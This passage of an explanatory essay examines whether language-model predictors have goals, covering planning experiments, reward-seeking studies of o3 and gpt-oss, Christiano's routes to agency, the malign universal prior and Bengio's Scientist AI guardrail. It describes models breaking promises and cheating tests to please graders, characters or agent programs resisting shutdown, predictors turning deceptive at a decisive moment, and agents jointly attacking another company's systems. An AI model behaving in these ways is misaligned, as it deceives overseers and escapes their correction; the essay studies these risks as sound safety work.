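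The same models planned much less when they completed rhyming couplets. They often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom chose the earlier words of the line to lead up to it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also found that models could have information about a rhyme without using it. In the largest models tested from three families, the internal state at the end of the first line contained readable information about the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models continued to rely on the rhyme word in the first line.

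These experiments mostly used models that were trained further after pretraining, so they do not show that prediction alone produces planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for that. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming tasks. In one task, the tuned model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. It wrote a comma partway through because it was preparing to write the "1" that selects the second item. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

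The tuned model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next. The base model also planned, though less effectively, and Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning had refined an ability the base model already had. Training only to predict text can therefore produce some planning, even in a model with about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

This weakens the case for step 2 without refuting it. A model that plans to write "accountant" has no evident preference about accountants, and its plan is complete once the word appears. One participant in the 2020 discussion thought internal lookahead was concerning only if it began to include things outside the intended software, such as the hardware or the people using it. The person who started the discussion asked whether there was an easy way to detect that change. The later experiments can detect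 a plan to write a particular word, but were not designed to detect a plan aimed at a reader.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Step 1 no longer describes the models most people use. Developers still train a network to predict text first, but they usually add reinforcement learning afterwards. The model writes an answer or carries out a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike GPT-3's original loss, the score depends on what the model itself has done, so training can select for behaviour that brings about a result.

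In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model learns to pursue the result its developers intend or the grader's approval, since the two sometimes differ. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests often can't detect it, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended result will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

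The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs:

1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and compared how often each copy broke it.

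The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognize that it was being tested and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

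| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model had broken promises about as often before it was given any documents, so the 87% figure does not mean that the documents taught it to break them. Its behaviour changed mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that its honesty depended largely on what it predicted would score well.

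To check whether the later model had simply absorbed all the documents more thoroughly, the researchers also used harmless preferences about programming style, such as which form of loop to write, and varied whose preferences conflicted. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided increasingly with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little. The increase was therefore specific to graders, though its strength varied across evaluations.

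A separate test used a version of gpt-oss-120b, another of OpenAI's downloadable models, that had learned in training to cheat on tests for a higher score. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

These results come closer to showing a goal than anything the forum writers had for GPT-3. The researchers changed the model's belief about how to win approval, and its behaviour changed as an observer would predict for someone who wanted approval. This tendency appeared in tasks as different as keeping a promise and formatting code, whereas Dale's wish to sell the car belonged to one story. Højmark and colleagues still treat it as depending on context, and a model might please its grader on programming tasks without doing so in ordinary conversation. Their definition also does not distinguish a model that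 wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim.

The tendency to side with the grader grew during training that rewarded the grader's approval, which is roughly what we would expect from Ngo's selection argument. The findings do not show that a base model has this tendency, because even the earlier version of o3 had undergone some reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more of this training. They also warn that it may be hard to remove, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets the same high score as one that does what its developers intended.

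## Would a predictor without goals be safe?

If GPT-3 had no goals, as the second step of the argument about predictors claims, it would have had no reason to seek power or to stop anyone from switching it off. Its safety would still have depended on what people did with its forecasts, because acting on a forecast can cause harm.

### Misuse and imitation

A person with a harmful goal could misuse a predictor that has no goals. For example, a dishonest car dealer could ask GPT-3 for a letter falsely assuring buyers that a car's brakes are fine, then send it to a thousand people. A pure predictor may be easier to misuse than a system with decent values, because it will write a refusal only if a refusal is a likely continuation of the text. Any further protection has to come from more training or a separate filter.

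One could reply that the dealer might have written the letter without help, and that the law can punish the dealer either way. This reply is fairly good for GPT-3, whose short articles were about as convincing as an ordinary writer's, but it is weaker for a model that can supply skills the user lacks, such as breaking into a computer system.

Characters are another source of harm. Dale's lies mislead only the couple in the story, but if a program sends his lines to real customers, they will be misled too, whether or not the network cares about the sale. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may infer from a prompt what sort of person is speaking, and then write what such a person would do to achieve a goal that the prompt never mentioned. Many people want to protect themselves, so a character might resist a shutdown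 even if the network had no wish to protect itself.

In a 2022 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that imitating people does not lead to superhumanly clever actions, even if the people have bad aims. Bengio and colleagues doubt that imitation sets such a limit. The models learn from almost all written text rather than from one person, and developers can run many copies, give them fast search tools and let them share information faster than people can. Even if each Dale were only as clever as a real salesman, a million of them working all night could do much more damage than one salesman could.

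### Turning forecasts into actions

People can also use a predictor to choose actions by telling it the result they want. A prompt might read "Dale sold the hatchback at 8 pm because at 7 pm he", and the predictor would continue with an action that tends to come before a sale. The user could then take that action.

Some invented figures show how this can go wrong. Suppose that 90% of the salesmen in the relevant texts are honest and sell to 20% of their customers, while the other 10% hide faults and sell to 60%. If the prompt says that a salesman made a sale, the probability that he hid a fault rises from 10% to

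(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

If it says that he sold to ten customers in a row, and the customers decided independently, the odds are 6,561 to 1 that he hides faults. Both forecasts are correct, and the network doesn't need to prefer dishonesty to make them. The more ambitious the requested result, the more weight an accurate forecast will give to methods that achieve it, including ones the user didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the predictor they propose, because producing likely plans for a given result might resemble maximizing a reward.

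This use of a predictor has two safeguards. The forecasts stay fairly close to what people have done before, and the user can read a plan before carrying it out. Both safeguards are weaker when the user wants a result that nobody has achieved, because there are few precedents and the user may be unable to judge the plan. A forecast can also influence the event it describes, for example if a predicted election result persuades some people not to vote.

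A program can remove the human reader altogether. A dealership might write one that repeats these steps:

1. Ask the network for 20 emails that a salesman might send to a customer.
2. Ask it how likely the customer is to buy after reading each one.
3. Send the email with the highest probability.
4. Add the customer's reply to the prompt and start again.

The network still only makes forecasts, but the whole system compares options by their outcomes and adapts when the customer objects, which are two of the traits on Ngo's list. If the program could also control the dealership's computers, it might block a shutdown because the network correctly forecast that a shutdown would reduce sales. Choosing the highest of many forecasts also tends to select forecasts that are too high.

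This design has an advantage over a network with a hidden goal because its goal is in code that people can read. They can limit the available actions and require approval for risky ones. But they can also write the wrong goal, as in Russell's example of the robot that fetches coffee, and using a goal-free network doesn't prevent that.

### Economic pressure and dependence

A dealership that checks every email will be slower than a rival that lets its program send them without review. Ngo expected this kind of pressure to be stronger for broader tasks, because an AI doing a broad task is more valuable if it can work out how to do it. A developer could start with a safe predictor and still have good commercial reasons to turn it into an agent.

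Developers can resist this pressure. Ngo thought most safety researchers would prefer to build less agentic systems first and use them to help make later agents safe. Companies also have reasons to avoid products they cannot control. But the plan to build less agentic systems first depends on all the leading developers holding back, either voluntarily or because rules require it.

People might also give a system power that it never sought. Ngo's example was an AI that trades on the stock market very well without understanding how its trades affect society. Similarly, a bank might start by consulting a predictor about loans, then dismiss the staff who checked its predictions. If the predictions later became unreliable, the same mistake could affect every applicant.

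A system without goals would not resist if the bank took the decisions back, so this danger is easier to correct than the danger from a power-seeking AI. The bank might still struggle to take them back if nobody remembered how to assess a loan, or if its competitors kept their cheaper systems.

### Christiano's five ways

The 2022 forum discussion began when a user asked why a language model would ever start trying to achieve things in the world instead of just producing text. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, listed five ways it could happen:

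- The model imitates an agent.
- People use it to predict which actions would have led to a given result.
- It learns some goal-directed thinking because this improves its predictions, and the thinking carries over to other situations in unpredictable ways.
- Developers train it further with reinforcement learning.
- An outer program uses its forecasts of consequences to select actions.

Christiano thought imitation was probably the most common of these at the time, and not very dangerous as long as the model imitated someone with good aims. He expected people to use the other methods that involve deliberate choices because they would be more productive, especially once models became superhuman.

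The network could also learn goal-directed thinking because it helps with prediction, which involves no such choice. This seemed to him more speculative than the other ways but the most worrying. A model might predict well only because doing so served some other goal, and it could then pass tests for the same reason. Assuming that the network has no goals rules this out, but reinforcement learning could change the network so that the assumption no longer holds. Imitation, prediction from results and an outer program remain possible even if the network never acquires a goal.

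Another participant gave about a 45% chance that training a model to predict actions from results would be much safer than reinforcement learning, because the model would only simulate an agent. Martín Soto replied that this might not be much safer, since a simulated agent could treat the language model as part of its environment and act deceptively so that the model kept simulating it. This could happen even if the network itself had no goals, though the simulated agent would have to be very capable.

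The user who asked the original question had not understood how a model could go from producing text to having behaviour. In 2026 they wrote that it now seemed "blindingly obvious" how people could use language models as agents.

### The universal prior

All these dangers come from what people do to the predictor or with its forecasts. Christiano had made a stranger argument in 2016, which implies that even an ideal predictor might give deliberately harmful answers. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) brought this argument to more forum readers. The argument was also the source of the "implicit prior" worry in the thread about GPT-3.

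The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, favours short programs, however long they take to run. To predict what someone will type next, a program could therefore simulate the universe from its beginning and read off the answer. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants were simulating ours.

Xu compared this with an awkward programming language in which programmers must type almost every letter ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to start up an ordinary language and write the rest in that. In the same way, the shortest good predictor might contain other beings who do the predicting. The argument then has four steps:

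1. Some short programs generate simple universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. These beings work out that their universe has a short description, so its output has a lot of weight in the universal prior.
3. They look for places in other universes where someone is using the prior to make an important decision.
4. They output correct predictions until that decision, then a false one that serves their own aims.

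Xu guessed that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe. The observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so specifying the universe would add comparatively few.

One objection is that a program which predicts honestly and then switches to lying must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu answered that the beings would think of the switch themselves, so nobody has to write it into the program. Another objection is that the beings' aims might cancel out if many civilizations tried to influence the same decision. Xu replied that a single simple universe could have most of the influence over any one decision.

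The argument is hard to apply to real predictors because no computer can calculate the universal prior. Xu accepted that the argument might therefore be irrelevant in practice, but noted that Christiano had made roughly the same one about neural networks. Christiano suggested that the simplest mechanism that predicts well might be something like an agent that is trying to predict well, perhaps for reasons of its own, so the network would not need to contain a civilization.

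*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by nostalgebraist, questions whether the beings could know enough to carry out their plan. They could not calculate the universal prior, which is the one they could influence. They could calculate a more practical prior, but it would have to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is slow, so they would have little influence over it. A commenter replied that they would not need an exact calculation, just as an expert can influence a government's decision without simulating the whole government.

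Other critics thought the comparison with neural networks was wrong. One pointed out that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. An opponent answered that the theory could easily cover programs of a fixed size. According to *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Christiano himself thought that networks which never reuse their parameters were probably harmless, because every step of computation would need its own parameters. GPT-3 has different parameters in each of its 96 layers but reuses them for every token, so it only partly fits this description.

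Later work has not settled the question. *From SLT to AIT* derives limits on the prediction errors of certain neural networks, in an attempt to connect their learning with a restricted form of Solomonoff's theory. Such limits would show that the networks learn to predict accurately, but not that they contain anything like Xu's beings. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth took the argument more seriously than before but still had many reservations.

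GPT-3 did too little computation per token to simulate such beings, so they are not a realistic concern for it. Christiano's more general worry is harder to dismiss for future models, but it is mainly a reason to doubt the assumption that a predictor has no goals.

### A predictor designed to be safe

In a 2025 paper, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a predictor meant to be safe by design. One part would generate theories to explain a body of data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

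GPT-3 estimates what someone would write next, which may be a lie or a mistake. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that someone wrote it, then estimate separately whether the sentence is true. If Dale says the brakes are fine, it would include his wish to sell the car among the possible reasons he said so.

Several features of the design should make goals less likely. The training objective would depend on a fixed set of data, not on what happened after the system answered. Each question would have a single correct probability, so an internal agent could not exploit a choice among equally good answers. The system would keep no memory between questions. Users could also ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, so that the answer could not influence the event.

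Bengio and colleagues also respond to Christiano's worry about hidden agents. They first argue that adding ten bits of instructions for an agent to a theory would divide the theory's prior probability by 1,024, and that a real agent would probably need many more bits. Xu had already answered a similar objection by arguing that intelligent beings might arise inside a short program without anyone adding instructions for them. Their second argument is stronger. The system would have limited computing power, so using any of it for secret plans would make its predictions worse.

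Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions to cause a disaster. Such predictors are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and training that ignores the consequences of answers does not directly favor them. They prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce one.

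The argument applies to a real system only as far as its assumptions hold, and coordinated errors might be more common than assumed. A single false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could make many answers wrong in the same direction. The 2026 paper also gives no complete algorithm for an important part of the design, the process for separating facts from people's claims. It states only what that process must achieve.

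Critics have questioned whether the system would stay free of goals. Raymond D, commenting on the 2025 paper, thought that a powerful system that forms hypotheses about the world would probably form some about itself. Mismatches between its model and reality could then produce something equivalent to lasting goals, even if the system had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the proposal overlooks what would happen if it succeeded, and that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents.

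Another forum reader saw Scientist AI as the latest of many proposals for AI systems that only answer questions. In the reader's view, none had worked especially well, partly because people could gain money and power by building agents instead. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio agreed that there is demand for agents and that people are building them, and said that a predictor without goals could help monitor them in the short term.

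The 2026 paper describes such a monitor, which it calls a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if it goes ahead and if it does nothing. The guardrail compares these two figures as log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). If the probability of harm is 5% with the action and 1% without it, the difference is

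log(0.05 / 0.95) − log(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 1.65

The guardrail would block the action with a threshold of 1 but allow it with a threshold of 2. Someone has to choose the threshold and decide which harms to check for, and a user who controls the software could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument, and they note that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent.

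### Language models as agents

Companies now routinely run language models as agents. They connect a model to tools such as a web browser or a computer's command line, give it a task, and let it repeatedly act and read the results without human input. Agents can also affect one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents in an OpenAI evaluation worked together to attack another company's systems, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate.

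That incident is more relevant to the prediction that people would modify language models than to whether a pure predictor is safe, because developers usually train models like the one involved with reinforcement learning as well. A developer who had a safe predictor in 2020 could not have promised that the systems built from it would be safe.

If the network has no goals, the four-step argument supports the conclusion that there is no reason to expect it to seek power, resist correction or deceive people for purposes of its own, as long as it only produces forecasts. The argument does not show that using the network is safe, even if nobody changes its parameters. A better reason to expect limited harm from GPT-3 was that it often failed at the tasks people gave it, but that reason became weaker with each more capable model.
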